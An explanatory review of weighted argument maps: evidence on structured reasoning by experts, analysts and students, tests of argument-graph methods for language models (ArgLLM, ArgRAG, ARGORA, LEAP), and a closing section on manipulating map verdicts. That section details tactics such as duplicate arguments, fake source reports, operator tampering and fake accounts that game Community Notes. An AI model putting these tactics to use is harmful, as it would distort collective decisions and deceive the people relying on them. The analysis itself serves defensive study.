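The exact weights matter little because different weighted sums of the same attributes tend to agree. Suppose one formula counts attribute X twice as heavily as attribute Y, and another does the reverse. Their results correlate at 0.80 if X and Y are uncorrelated, and at 0.93 if X and Y correlate at 0.5.

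Later reviews mostly support Dawes, though with smaller gaps between formulas and experts. Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues (2013), in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, combined 25 samples of job and university applicants. The experts had roughly the same information as the formulas, and often more. The formulas' predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with job performance, against 0.28 for the experts'. For university grades the figures were 0.58 and 0.48, and for other academic outcomes, such as completing a degree, 0.47 and 0.46. Formulas usually predict less accurately for people outside the data they were fitted to, and the strictest correction for this removed their advantage on two of the five outcomes.

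In mental health, *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies and found statistical methods somewhat more accurate than practitioners. In medical diagnosis, however, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) concluded from a limited set of studies that such rules are "rarely superior to clinical judgment".

Neither correlations nor rankings show whether a formula is calibrated. Correlations stay the same if someone doubles every prediction. Scaling the total in the log-odds rule up or down changes the bus-lane verdict, but it wouldn't change the order if a city used the rule to rank ten routes. Dawes defends correlation by arguing that most social choices involve picking the best candidates from a set, which requires only a ranking. Readers need more than a ranking to know whether a score of 0.80 means an 80% chance.

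### What a one-off question lacks

Every Oregon applicant could be compared on test score, grades and quality of college. Higher was better on all three, and the faculty later supplied ratings to check the predictions against. The bus-lane map lacks most of these features. Its arguments count for or against the lane, although the years of falling ridership could count either way. Another route's map might contain entirely different arguments, so the weights on one map can't be tested on the other. There will also be only one outcome to check the bus-lane map against.

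Equal weights hardly change the bus-lane verdict. With all five arguments at 0.5, it is 0.56 under DF-QuAD, 0.60 under quadratic energy and 0.75 under log-odds, compared with 0.59, 0.63 and 0.80 with unequal weights. But the verdict then depends entirely on how many arguments there are on each side. Adding one more supporting argument at 0.5 raises the log-odds verdict from 0.75 to 0.90. The Oregon formula didn't have this weakness, because it used the same three attributes for every applicant.

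A transport agency could build a formula of that kind by recording the same five attributes of every planned bus lane, such as closure length and recent ridership trend. According to Dawes, fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per attribute to predict new cases more accurately than equal weights. For five attributes, that means at least 75 to 100 lanes, so the agency should start with equal weights.

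Such a formula would leave out facts that matter in only one case, such as the free fares in the other city. This is the best reason to draw a map instead. Kuncel and colleagues note that in hiring and admissions, experts' departures from a formula have added little or no accuracy, because experts also weigh information inconsistently, which offsets any real insights. But those were routine cases with standard information, and the finding may not hold when an unusual fact makes the main piece of evidence worthless.

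Structured weighing can also help settle a dispute that has no correct answer. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to replace their standard bullet with a hollow-point one, and civil liberties groups objected. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve, and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those criteria. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman weighted stopping power, risk of serious injury and risk to bystanders equally. This led them to a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the standard one and was less likely to injure them, and all sides accepted it. The weights mattered only for choosing among eight bullets, since every other bullet was clearly worse than at least one alternative. Separating the experts' question from the policymakers' question mattered more, and a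 map of the bus-lane dispute can also do this.

### A trial with intelligence analysts

Intelligence agencies have heavily promoted structured techniques since the failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq's supposed weapons. In one of the best known, the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), an analyst makes a table with hypotheses as columns and evidence as rows, and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis, from −2 to +2. Only the negative ratings count, and the hypothesis with the total closest to zero ranks first. Suppose four pieces of evidence fit hypothesis A very well and a fifth strongly conflicts with it, while the first four are neutral on hypothesis B and the fifth mildly conflicts with it. A scores −2 and B scores −1, so B ranks first even though none of the evidence supports it.

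In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned half of 50 British intelligence analysts to take a half-day course in the method (ACH) and use it on a test problem. The other half worked on the problem however they liked. The problem was to identify a captured man's tribe. The analysts knew what share of the population belonged to each of four tribes, and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe. Bayes's theorem gives the correct probabilities if the characteristics are independent within each tribe.

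| Tribe | Share of population | Correct probability | Probability from the 12 characteristics alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 35% |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 16% |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 34% |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 15% |

The last column shows each correct probability divided by the tribe's population share, with the results rescaled to add up to 100%. The characteristics fit the Acanda and the Conda about equally well, so the correct probabilities for these two tribes differ mainly because of their population shares. ACH has no step for considering such base rates. Only 3 of the 25 analysts who used ACH considered them, compared with 13 of the 25 who didn't use it.

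The method made no clear difference to the answers. In the ACH group, 36% chose Conda, compared with 33% of the others. The sample was small, so an effect of 25 percentage points in either direction remains possible. The trial also tested ACH as analysts use it in practice, not as the manual describes it. Only five analysts in the ACH group followed the instruction to count just the inconsistent evidence, and nine reached a conclusion that didn't match their own table.

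The analysts also gave each tribe a probability. Each analyst's probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the other group. The average error per tribe was 26 percentage points with ACH and 21 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups would have done better by giving every tribe 25%, for an average error of 13.5 points, or by repeating the population shares, for an error of 9.5.

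Analysts who used ACH were much better at rating which characteristics were informative (their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with the correct ones, against 0.17 for the other analysts), but those who rated them well were no more accurate about the tribes. Simple corrections afterwards improved accuracy more than ACH did. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100% reduced the average error for both groups together from 23 points to 15, and averaging the adjusted probabilities of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Part of the gain from averaging is automatic, since averaging even random answers brings them closer to 25% each.

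Other evidence on ACH is sparse. A 2019 test by Martha Whitesmith found that ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Dhami and colleagues describe a 20-student trial comparing plain ACH with a version that added prompts for premises and critical questions. Students using the added prompts covered more ground and stated more of their assumptions, but it is unclear whether their conclusions were more accurate.

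### Groups that build Bayesian networks

BARD (Bayesian Argumentation via Delphi) had much better results on similar problems. This software helps a small group build a Bayesian network. Members work alone at first, then see one another's work and revise their own. The software does the arithmetic, including the base rates.

In an experiment that Kevin Korb and colleagues published in 2020, 25 teams used BARD on three reasoning problems over five weeks. The comparison group was 58 individuals who had ordinary office software and could use pen-and-paper techniques. The BARD teams scored higher on every problem, by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations. A difference of 1.4 puts the average team above about 92% of the individuals.

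The comparison mixes the effect of the software with the effect of working in a team. In an earlier experiment by the same project, individuals with the software beat individuals without it by about 0.8 standard deviations, so the software probably accounts for a good part of the difference. The developers ran these tests and wrote the problems, whose answers could be calculated from the information provided. The results therefore show that people combine given probabilities much better with a tool that applies the right formula, but not that they supply better probabilities. The six analysts of COVID-19's origin could all do the arithmetic, but they still disagreed by factors of thousands about a single piece of evidence.

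Three problems are also too few to measure calibration. A team could solve all of them and still be badly overconfident about real events, where it has to estimate the likelihood ratios itself.

### What students learn from argument mapping

Courses in argument mapping use few or no numbers. Students read a passage, work out its conclusion and the reasons for it, and draw the connections. In the early 2000s, Tim van Gelder and colleagues taught a one-semester course like this at the University of Melbourne. Students gained about 0.8 standard deviations on a standard multiple-choice test of critical thinking, much more than students usually gain in a semester at university. But the researchers hadn't randomly assigned students to the course, so they had to compare them with students in other studies.

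A 2018 study by Simon Cullen and colleagues compared Princeton students who took a 12-week seminar on mapping arguments from philosophy papers with students who didn't. The seminar students improved by 0.71 standard deviations more on logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test. Graders who didn't know which students had taken the seminar also marked their essays 0.87 standard deviations higher than essays from a parallel lecture course. The seminar students understood the arguments and organised their essays better.

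The students had chosen the seminar and got weekly individual feedback, so the maps may not explain the whole gain. Still, the improvement was large and carried over to a test that contained no maps. The test measures whether someone can see what follows from a passage or what would weaken it. A student who has learned this should notice that free fares undercut the argument about the similar lane. But students don't have to judge whether the passage is true or say how confident they are, so the test doesn't show whether they would give the ridership claim a more accurate probability.

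### What listing reasons does to confidence

One set of experiments did measure calibration. In 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff asked people general-knowledge questions with two possible answers, then asked how likely their chosen answer was to be right. People are usually overconfident on such questions, but the participants' confidence became markedly more realistic when they first had to list reasons for and against each answer.

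In a second experiment, people chose an answer and then wrote a reason for it, a reason against it, or one of each. Writing a reason against the answer improved calibration, while writing only a reason for it made no difference. This suggests that people think of supporting reasons without being asked. The result also supports putting cons on a map, but the experiment didn't test scoring and combining them, since participants used no weights or formula. Participants also thought of the objections themselves, so someone who reads cons written by a language model might not benefit in the same way.

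Analysing reasons can also make choices worse. In a study published in 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. Ratings by students who simply tasted the jams had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ranking, compared with 0.11 for students who wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it. In a second experiment, students chose among college courses, and the choices of those who analysed their reasons agreed less with expert opinion.

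Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, and then change their minds to match them. This conflicts with Dawes's view that people are good at picking the right attributes, but Dawes was mostly writing about experts, and the students judging the jams weren't experts. Expert opinion is also a doubtful standard for what someone else should enjoy. The finding matters more for deciding whether to build the bus lane than for judging the ridership claim. Residents can easily write "trips will be four minutes shorter", but they may find it harder to explain why they like a street the way it is, so a map may leave those reasons out.

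### Which pooling rules people prefer

When a group makes a map together, someone also has to decide how to combine the members' opinions. Mark Klein's team at MIT developed the Deliberatorium, a website where large groups add ideas and arguments to one shared tree. In a trial at the University of Naples, about 200 students used it to debate biofuels. The trial showed that a group that large can organise a debate in a single map, but it didn't test whether the students reached a correct conclusion, and a policy question about biofuels has no correct answer to check against.

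Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence*, asked 400 Americans how committees should pool their votes on arguments. In one story, a committee considers whether the government should stock up on medicines because a virologist has warned of a flu pandemic. Journalists say the virologist has a financial interest in the companies that make the medicines, and the virologist's employer denies it. Six members believe the employer and four believe the journalists. The committee can follow the majority and recommend stocking up, or declare itself undecided to avoid contradicting any member.

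Participants followed the majority in 64% of their answers. They did so less often when the decision would harm someone, such as by banning a football player (59%, against 68% when it wouldn't), and less often when the vote was 6 to 4 (58%) than when it was 9 to 1. The paper reports 64% for the 9-to-1 votes, but its overall average and test statistics imply about 70%. Telling participants that every member would have to defend the decision, or share the blame for a mistake, made no detectable difference.

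These answers show which rule people find appropriate but don't establish which is accurate. Suppose the virologist is equally likely to have a financial interest or not, and the members judge independently. If each member is right 60% of the time, a 6-to-4 vote for the employer makes the employer's account 69% likely, and a 9-to-1 vote makes it 96% likely. If misleading documents leave each member right only 40% of the time, the same 9-to-1 vote makes it 4% likely. The larger majority would then be more misleading, although participants were more willing to follow it. Nobody told participants how reliable the members were, and no story had a correct answer.

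Formal work on pooling has the same gap. *A Model to Support Collective Reasoning* (Ganzer, Criado and colleagues, 2023) describes a model in which people rate every statement in a debate from −1 to +1, and also rate the links between statements. In its example, three residents rate a proposed sports centre at 0.9, −0.5 and −0.5. The average is −0.03, a narrow rejection. But the same residents' ratings of the centre's three immediate consequences (a less historic neighbourhood, richer residents and new businesses) average +0.21, which supports building it. Ganzer and colleagues compare pooling rules by their formal properties and computing time, neither of which can show which average is closer to the truth.

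### How large a test of calibration would have to be

The best-supported finding is that mapping helps people understand arguments. There are also signs that structured methods help them cover more ground, state their assumptions and recognise informative evidence. None of the trials of ACH, BARD or mapping courses measured whether people's stated probabilities matched how often claims came true. Koriat and colleagues did measure this, but the reasons in their study had no weights.

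A direct test would have forecasters judge many claims whose outcomes will soon be known, randomly assign which forecasts they make with a weighted map, and compare Brier scores. It would also need a condition in which they list reasons without weighting them. Otherwise, the benefit of thinking of objections could be mistaken for a benefit of the formula.

The bold and cautious methods that each forecast ten bus routes differed by 0.0225 in their Brier scores. A test would need about 220 independent claims to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. The trial with intelligence analysts used one problem, and the BARD trial used three.

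## Whether argument graphs make AI judgments more accurate

Language models are much easier to test than human forecasters because a researcher can give one model the same questions with and without a weighted argument map (called an argument graph in this literature) and count the correct answers. Results so far are mixed. Maps that a model builds from its own knowledge usually make it less accurate, unless the root claim starts from the model's direct opinion. Some other designs do better, but part of their accuracy also comes from a direct opinion.

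### How ArgLLM reaches a verdict

In ArgLLM (argumentative large language model), a 2024 system by Freedman and colleagues, a model writes arguments for and against a claim and scores each one. The claim itself starts with either a neutral score of 0.5 or a score from the model. The DF-QuAD algorithm then combines the scores, and the claim counts as true if its final score is above 0.5. The smaller version uses two arguments and the deeper version uses six. The prompts determine the links between arguments, so the reply to a request for a supporting argument is treated as support.

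With a neutral root and only two arguments, a supporter and an attacker, DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and log-odds all give the same label, because under each formula the claim's final score is above 0.5 exactly when the supporter has the higher score. A tie leaves the claim at 0.5, which ArgLLM labels false. *MArgE* (2025) describes a related method that uses several models, and its rule would label the same tie true. Ties may be common, because models' confidence scores cluster on a few values.

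The estimated starting score of the main claim can affect the verdict more than the arguments do. In one example, the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain has a supporting argument scored at 0.85 and an attacking argument scored at 0.70, and its final score is 0.75. From a neutral starting score of 0.5, DF-QuAD would have given only 0.575. The claim must therefore have started at about 0.71, and the arguments raised it by only about 0.04.

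Freedman and colleagues tested the system on claims about common misconceptions, claims that need several steps of reasoning, and claims from medical exams. Half the claims in each set were true. These are the average accuracies over 22 combinations of model and dataset.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ask whether the claim is true | 67% |
| Ask for a confidence score | 66% |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning first | 69% |
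| Map with two arguments, neutral root | 61% |
| Map with six arguments, neutral root | 62% |
| Map with two arguments, estimated root | 67% |
| Map with six arguments, estimated root | 66% |

The ArgLLM paper describes the method's accuracy as comparable to the alternatives. That is fair for the maps with an estimated root, but a confidence score without any arguments was about as accurate. With a neutral root, the two-argument map was less accurate than a direct question in 21 of the 22 combinations. For GPT-4o, the largest model in the study, accuracy on the medical claims was 85% with a direct question and 74% with this map.

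Freedman and colleagues suggest that even powerful models may have limited ability to write and score arguments without special training. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* describes a later system that trains one part to write arguments and another to score them, using the map's final score to guide training. Freedman and colleagues also value ArgLLM because users can contest a verdict by changing an argument's score, a benefit that accuracy doesn't measure.

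### A larger test on debates

In November 2026, Han and colleagues compared ArgLLM with other methods on 2,186 items from six collections of debates. The collections include Reddit discussions, formal debates, US Supreme Court arguments and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. Each item states an outcome, such as "the petitioner wins", and the system has to decide whether it happened.

Han and colleagues also designed their own map, which draws its arguments from the people in the debate. A language model reads the debate and writes one argument from each speaker's perspective, then labels which side it supports. In the deeper version, the model writes two more arguments per speaker, one supporting and one attacking an argument already on the map. The model scores arguments and links separately, and DF-QuAD combines the scores. The root's starting score comes from a different AI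 system, a commercial "decision model" that rates given answers instead of writing text.

| Method | Accuracy on debate items |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM with two arguments | 65.7% |
| ArgLLM with six arguments | 64.6% |
| Language model, direct answer | 74.4% |
| Language model, step-by-step reasoning | 75.6% |
| Language model, majority of five answers | 76.4% |
| Decision model, direct answer | 77.0% |
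| Speaker map, neutral root | 74.8% |
| Speaker map, root score from the language model | 75.3% |
| Speaker map, root score from the decision model | 78.4% |

ArgLLM made the language model about nine points less accurate, probably in part because the model invents two arguments of its own, which may miss what decided the debate. When Han and colleagues gave their own map a neutral root and a single score per argument, as in ArgLLM, it still reached 72.4%. The main remaining difference is that their map takes its arguments from what the speakers said.

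The speaker map was most accurate, at 78.4%, when it used two different AI systems. When the language model supplied every score, including the root's, accuracy was 75.3%, slightly better than its direct answers but worse than taking a majority of five answers, which needs no map. When the decision model supplied every score, accuracy was 76.5%, slightly below its own direct answers. The combination might have done better simply because it used two opinions, so Han and colleagues also averaged the two systems' direct predictions. This average was less accurate than the combined map, so the map seems to have added something, though a plain average is only one way to combine two opinions.

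Using the map raised accuracy by 1.4 points, or 31 items, over the decision model alone, and the gain came entirely from items where the decision model was unsure. Where its confidence was at least 80% (about 1,270 items), the map corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. That difference could be chance, but it gives no reason to build a map in such cases. On the other 900 or so items, the map produced a net gain of 39 correct answers, or about four points. A sensible design might therefore ask for a direct judgment first and build a map only if the answer is uncertain.

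Answers to the debate items are scored against what people decided, whether or not those people were right. The items also vary greatly in difficulty. Direct answers were 97% accurate on the Wikipedia discussions but only 59% accurate at predicting which side of a public debate would gain more support, and the speaker map raised that only to 60%. These figures don't measure calibration.

### Maps built from retrieved documents

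Many AI systems search for documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to turn the retrieved passages into an argument map. Each passage becomes an argument with a base score of 0.5. A language model labels it as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant, and the system drops the irrelevant ones. The model then looks for passages that support or contradict each other, and the system computes the verdict with the quadratic energy rule. If no passages remain, the model answers directly.

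The links between passages can make double counting worse. One supporting passage raises a neutral claim to 0.60. If the search also finds a copy of that passage, which adds no information, the claim rises to 0.75 because the rule counts both. ArgRAG's instructions would probably also lead the model to mark the two passages as supporting each other. That would raise each passage's strength from 0.50 to 0.65 and the claim's to 0.81.

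Even so, ArgRAG was more accurate than simpler methods in its first tests. With GPT-4.1-mini and ten passages per claim, it judged about 90% of public health claims correctly. The model alone judged about 84% correctly without any documents and 67% when it read the passages and answered directly. On claims by US presidential candidates, the figures were 80%, 73% and 72%, in the same order.

Han and colleagues got the opposite result on three other collections. These are their accuracies with ten passages per question.

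| Method | CONFACT | AVeriTeC | DeepFact-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 78.6% | 68.0% | 84.0% |
| Plain retrieval | 78.2% | 78.0% | 83.0% |
| ArgRAG | 68.7% | 62.3% | 79.5% |
| ArgRAG with scores for passages and links | 69.2% | 68.8% | 81.0% |

ArgRAG was less accurate than a model with no documents in every column. The quality of the passages may explain part of the conflict. Zhu and colleagues took theirs from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia for the health claims and from Reddit for the political ones, and reading them usually made the model less accurate. Dropping irrelevant passages and falling back on a direct answer is a good policy when most passages are useless. On AVeriTeC, plain retrieval raised accuracy by ten points, but ArgRAG still scored below the model with no documents. Passage quality can't be the whole explanation, because plain retrieval didn't help on the other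 two collections, and ArgRAG did worse than the model with no documents there too.

Equal base scores are another weakness when some sources are much better than others. Zhu and colleagues found that equal scores worked better than the search engine's relevance scores, but relevance scores don't measure credibility. In Han and colleagues' test, base scores from a model improved results on AVeriTeC by 6.5 points, but plain retrieval still did better.

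Their own method for documents uses a map without computing a numerical verdict. When two passages conflict, the more credible one attacks the other. The method first accepts every passage that nothing attacks. It then accepts any passage whose attackers are all attacked by accepted passages, and repeats this step until nothing changes. The language model then reads all the passages, along with their credibility scores and a note of which ones the method accepted.

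In one example, the question is whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole in a man's esophagus. A headline describes a burn, but the article beneath it attributes the tear to vomiting. The article has a credibility of 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the model follows the article and correctly answers no. With plain retrieval, it answered yes.

This method reached 80.3% on CONFACT, two points above plain retrieval, but scored slightly below it on the other two collections. Han and colleagues then limited the method to questions where the map rejected at least one passage, and used plain retrieval for the rest. The combination beat plain retrieval on all three collections, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. They added this restriction after analysing results on the same collections, so it needs a test on new ones.

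### Whether to let the model judge the map

A system can reach a judgment from an argument map by applying a combining rule or by asking a model to read the map and decide. Han and colleagues tested both methods on the debates. The rule was right on 78.4% of items. A language model given the same arguments, links and scores, including the decision model's opinion, was right on 75.1%, compared with 73.9% when it was given only the arguments.

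The rule's 3.3-point advantage is good evidence that explicit calculation can help, though part of it may come from keeping the root score in the calculation. The decision model's opinion alone was right 77.0% of the time, so the judge would have done better to copy it than to weigh it against the arguments. For documents, calculation was less accurate than a model's judgment. On AVeriTeC, calculating a verdict from a weighted map gave 76.4%, while the model that read the passages with the map's notes reached 77.9%, or 80.5% with the restriction.

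*Can LLMs Judge Debates?* compared models' rankings of arguments with those of QuAD, a formal rule, giving the models only the text of each debate. On short online debates, the average correlation was 0.11 with a plain instruction and 0.46 with three worked examples of step-by-step analysis (1 would be a perfect match). On the jury debate from the play *Twelve Angry Men*, the best average was 0.35, and agreement was weaker in the acts with more arguments.

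The four models are old by the standards of late 2026. The comparison is also flawed, because every argument started at 0.5 and QuAD's ranking therefore depends only on which arguments attack or support which others. A model that ranked a terrible argument last would score lower if nobody in the debate had attacked that argument. Low agreement shows that the models weren't reproducing QuAD's calculation, but their rankings could still be reasonable.

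*ARGORA* offers more favourable evidence for calculation. Three copies of a model each answer a question, and each answer becomes the root of its own map. The copies then add arguments for and against the answers. The system removes arguments too similar to ones it already has, uses DF-QuAD to score each answer, and picks the one with the highest score. A separate judgment by the model can sometimes overrule the result.

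With GPT-4o-mini, ARGORA beat all four methods that used no map on four of seven benchmarks, tied with the best of them on one and fell slightly short on two. The largest gain was on questions about common misconceptions, where it scored 88.2%, compared with 82.6% for the best alternative. Across all the questions, it was right on about 69%, compared with 67% for a majority vote among three step-by-step answers. ARGORA also uses three copies of the model, but it does extra work writing and scoring arguments, so a vote among more answers might have closed some of the gap.

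ARGORA also lets us compare, within the same map, the answer that scores highest before the arguments are counted with the one that scores highest afterwards. When the copies disagreed, counting the arguments corrected more answers than it spoiled on six of the seven benchmarks. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that arguments can improve on a model's first answer. Using a small model, ARGORA also correctly identified a ransomware report as fabricated, while two larger models judged it real. That result is less convincing, because it covers a single report and a system that called every report fabricated would also have been right.

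### Uncertainty estimates and Brier scores

Neither ARGORA nor ArgRAG gained much from changing the combining rule, probably because rules that give different scores often give the same label. Zhou and colleagues report Brier scores for ArgLLM, which depend on the scores themselves and not just the labels.

The researchers asked a model for its confidence and also tried three methods that compare ten versions of an argument. Semantic entropy groups the versions by meaning and measures how widely they spread across the groups. Eccentricity uses a second model to judge which versions imply each other, and measures how far they lie from a common centre. LUQ averages how strongly the versions in each pair agree with rather than contradict each other.

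All three measure how consistently a model makes an argument, not how good the argument is. If a model repeated a popular myth ten times, the myth would get a high score. To convert the results to a scale from 0 to 1, Zhou and colleagues sorted them into 20 groups and spread the groups across the scale, so some arguments scored near 0 and others near 1 even if all were equally strong. They acknowledge that this probably hurt the methods' calibration.

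The final scores were often poor as probabilities, even with stated confidence, the best method overall. In 11 of 36 tests, the Brier score was above 0.25, which is worse than answering 0.5 every time. Higher accuracy didn't always bring a better Brier score, as these results for two-argument maps on common misconceptions show.

| Model | Root claim | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Neutral | 62.6% | 0.217 |
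| Llama 3.1 8B | Estimated | 66.4% | 0.253 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Neutral | 68.2% | 0.234 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Estimated | 73.2% | 0.209 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Neutral | 74.8% | 0.170 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Estimated | 81.6% | 0.135 |

With an estimated root, Llama got more claims right, but its Brier score became worse than it would have been if it had given every claim a probability of 0.5. Gemma had the worst result, on the medical claims with an estimated root and a six-argument map. It was right 58% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.353. A system with that accuracy would get the same score by expressing 91% confidence in every verdict.

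GPT-4o-mini did much better, so a stronger model may produce more useful scores. But Zhou and colleagues compared maps only with other maps. Their results don't show whether GPT-4o-mini's Brier score of 0.135 is better or worse than the score the model would have achieved by stating its confidence in each claim without a map.

### Forecasting systems that weigh evidence

Forecasting is a better test of calibration, because the answers aren't known yet and so can't be in the model's training data. ARGORA mentions a 2025 system by Görür and colleagues that combines maps from several AI agents into a forecast. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses likelihoods instead of support and attack scores.

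LEAP sets a starting probability from past data or, failing that, from a model that sees none of the evidence. A model then reads each piece of evidence separately and chooses a label for how strongly it favours each possible answer. The system converts the labels into likelihoods, groups evidence from a common source, and keeps one item per group. It combines the remaining items using Bayes's theorem. For a yes-or-no claim, this means adding log-odds, although LEAP can also give the evidence less weight. Finally, the system recalculates the result without each item in turn to show how much that item contributed.

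Chen and colleagues compared LEAP with a single prompt in which the model reads all the same evidence and gives a forecast. LEAP improved most measures of accuracy and calibration across several models, and it still did better when they controlled for the starting probability and the amount of computation. Of these studies, this one gives the most direct support for the idea that explicit weighing can improve calibration. However, some of the test questions weren't forecasts but came from collections that test whether a system can find existing information.

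Reading each item separately stops one striking document from biasing how the model judges the others, but it also hides how the items interact. On the bus-lane map, LEAP would show the model that ridership rose elsewhere without showing that buses there became free in the same month. The model would give the rise a high likelihood ratio. When it later read about the free fares, it could count them as neutral or as evidence against the claim, but it couldn't lower the ratio it had already given the rise. Keeping one item per source wouldn't help if the two facts came from different reports.

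A simpler approach is to tell the model to use Bayesian reasoning and do the arithmetic itself. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), for example, uses a prompt that tells the model to estimate the probability that a patient has a condition by starting from how common the condition is in the general population and then updating on the evidence. Such a prompt produces no separate weights, so nobody can check whether the model did the calculation.

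There is little sign that this kind of prompt improves forecasts. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts and found that one written by an expert forecaster, based on conditional odds ratios, made forecasts less accurate than a control prompt did. The test didn't correct for the number of prompts compared, so this result could be a fluke. Telling models to consider base rates first made almost no difference. The three models' average Brier scores were all about 0.217, modestly better than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 0.5.

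Several direct forecasts combined are a stronger baseline for judging an argument map than a single forecast. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes earlier work in which the median forecast of twelve language models was about as accurate as a crowd of human forecasters. When a system uses several models to build its map, the median of those models' direct forecasts is therefore a fairer comparison than one model's answer.

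## Keeping the verdict from being manipulated

Researchers tested ArgLLM and its successors on fixed collections of claims, where nobody was trying to change the answer. But in a public map about a bus lane, the bus company, the shopkeepers and the drivers each want a particular verdict, and anyone who knows the combining rule can work out which change to the map would help them most.

### Who can change what

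*Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) separates people who add arguments from people who vote on a finished map, much as a court separates lawyers from jurors. When a language model builds the map, the people who wrote its source documents also have some influence, and whoever runs the system has the most. The examples below show one way each group could affect the bus-lane verdict, which starts at 0.59 under DF-QuAD.

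| Who | What they can change | Example | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Arguments and replies | Someone rebuts the falling-ridership argument | 0.68 |
| Voters | Weights | Angry drivers raise the closures from 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.465 |
| Authors of source documents | Which arguments the model finds | A fake report describes another successful lane | 0.63 |
| The operator | Everything, including links and the root claim | The operator files the rider survey as a con | 0.49 |

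The operator can also shift the verdict with the smallest change. Lowering the root claim's base score from 0.5 to 0.39 brings the verdict down to 0.50, while the weight of a single argument would have to change by at least 0.3 to do the same. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (2026) describes software that searches for changes to initial weights that would put two claims in a chosen order. An auditor could use such a search to find out how fragile a verdict is, but it could also help a manipulator choose which weight to change.

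### Copies and rebuttals

Suppose a supporter of the lane can either post copies of the strongest pro or rebut the falling-ridership argument, for example by arguing that ridership fell only because of a driver shortage that has since ended. The rebuttal has a strength of 0.6.

| Change to the map | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Ten copies of the strongest pro | 0.65 | 0.99 | above 0.999 |
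| One rebuttal of the falling ridership | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Ten copies of that rebuttal | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Two copies of the falling ridership | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

Under DF-QuAD, copies of a pro, like paraphrases, can't raise the verdict above 0.65 while the cons stay at 0.70. The rebuttal cuts the falling-ridership argument from 0.5 to 0.2, which lowers the cons to 0.52 and raises the verdict to 0.68, more than a thousand copies could. Under the other two rules, even one copy of the strongest pro raises the verdict more than the rebuttal does (to 0.80 and 0.94).

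The cap gives less protection than it seems to. It doesn't protect the pros' lead, because two extra copies of the falling-ridership argument are enough to change the label to false. It also depends on the cons staying strong. Someone who posted many rebuttals of both cons could reduce their strength almost to zero, and the verdict would rise to 0.94.

The log-odds rule is also vulnerable to extreme weights. If voters raise the similar lane's weight from 0.6 to 0.99, the verdict rises to 0.995, compared with 0.75 under quadratic energy and 0.65 under DF-QuAD. Each rule has different weak points, so a map-maker has to choose checks that suit the rule. This means reading the rebuttals of important arguments first under DF-QuAD, and looking for copied arguments and weights close to 1 under log-odds.

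### Coordinated votes

The most closely studied voting system of this kind is Community Notes, which the social network X uses for fact-checking. Volunteers write short notes about misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. The core algorithm explains each rating with a formula:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's quality + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

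X's Community Notes algorithm uses people's past ratings to estimate each person's viewpoint as a position on a single scale, which usually corresponds to political leaning. If only one side likes a note, the algorithm attributes that support to viewpoint rather than quality. The note's quality score rises when people on both sides like it, and X can show the note once the score passes 0.40. A map-maker could weight arguments in the same way, so that a large group with a shared viewpoint, such as drivers, couldn't raise an argument's weight by themselves.

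Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, showed that a small group can fake this agreement. Its accounts first build rating histories that make them appear to hold opposing views, then all support the same note. In tests on X's data, adding fewer than ten ratings could raise as many as 10.7% of the notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The figure was 7.0% when the fake accounts were limited to the range of viewpoints that simulated accounts had reached. Selvam and colleagues estimate the cost at about $30 per note, nearly all of it for phone-verified accounts.

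They also found that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, which would violate monotony in a combining rule. The algorithm in effect draws a line through the ratings, from one end of the political scale to the other, and uses the line's height in the middle as the note's score. Suppose everyone who has rated a note is moderately left-wing and likes it. If someone further to the left then dislikes it, the line tilts up towards the right, which raises its height in the middle.

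These results overstate how easy it is to manipulate X itself, because they cover only the core algorithm. X also has other defenses, such as looking for accounts that often rate the same notes. The tests didn't touch the live site. Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes. Fewer than ten ratings could not rescue any note that the algorithm already scored as clearly unhelpful.

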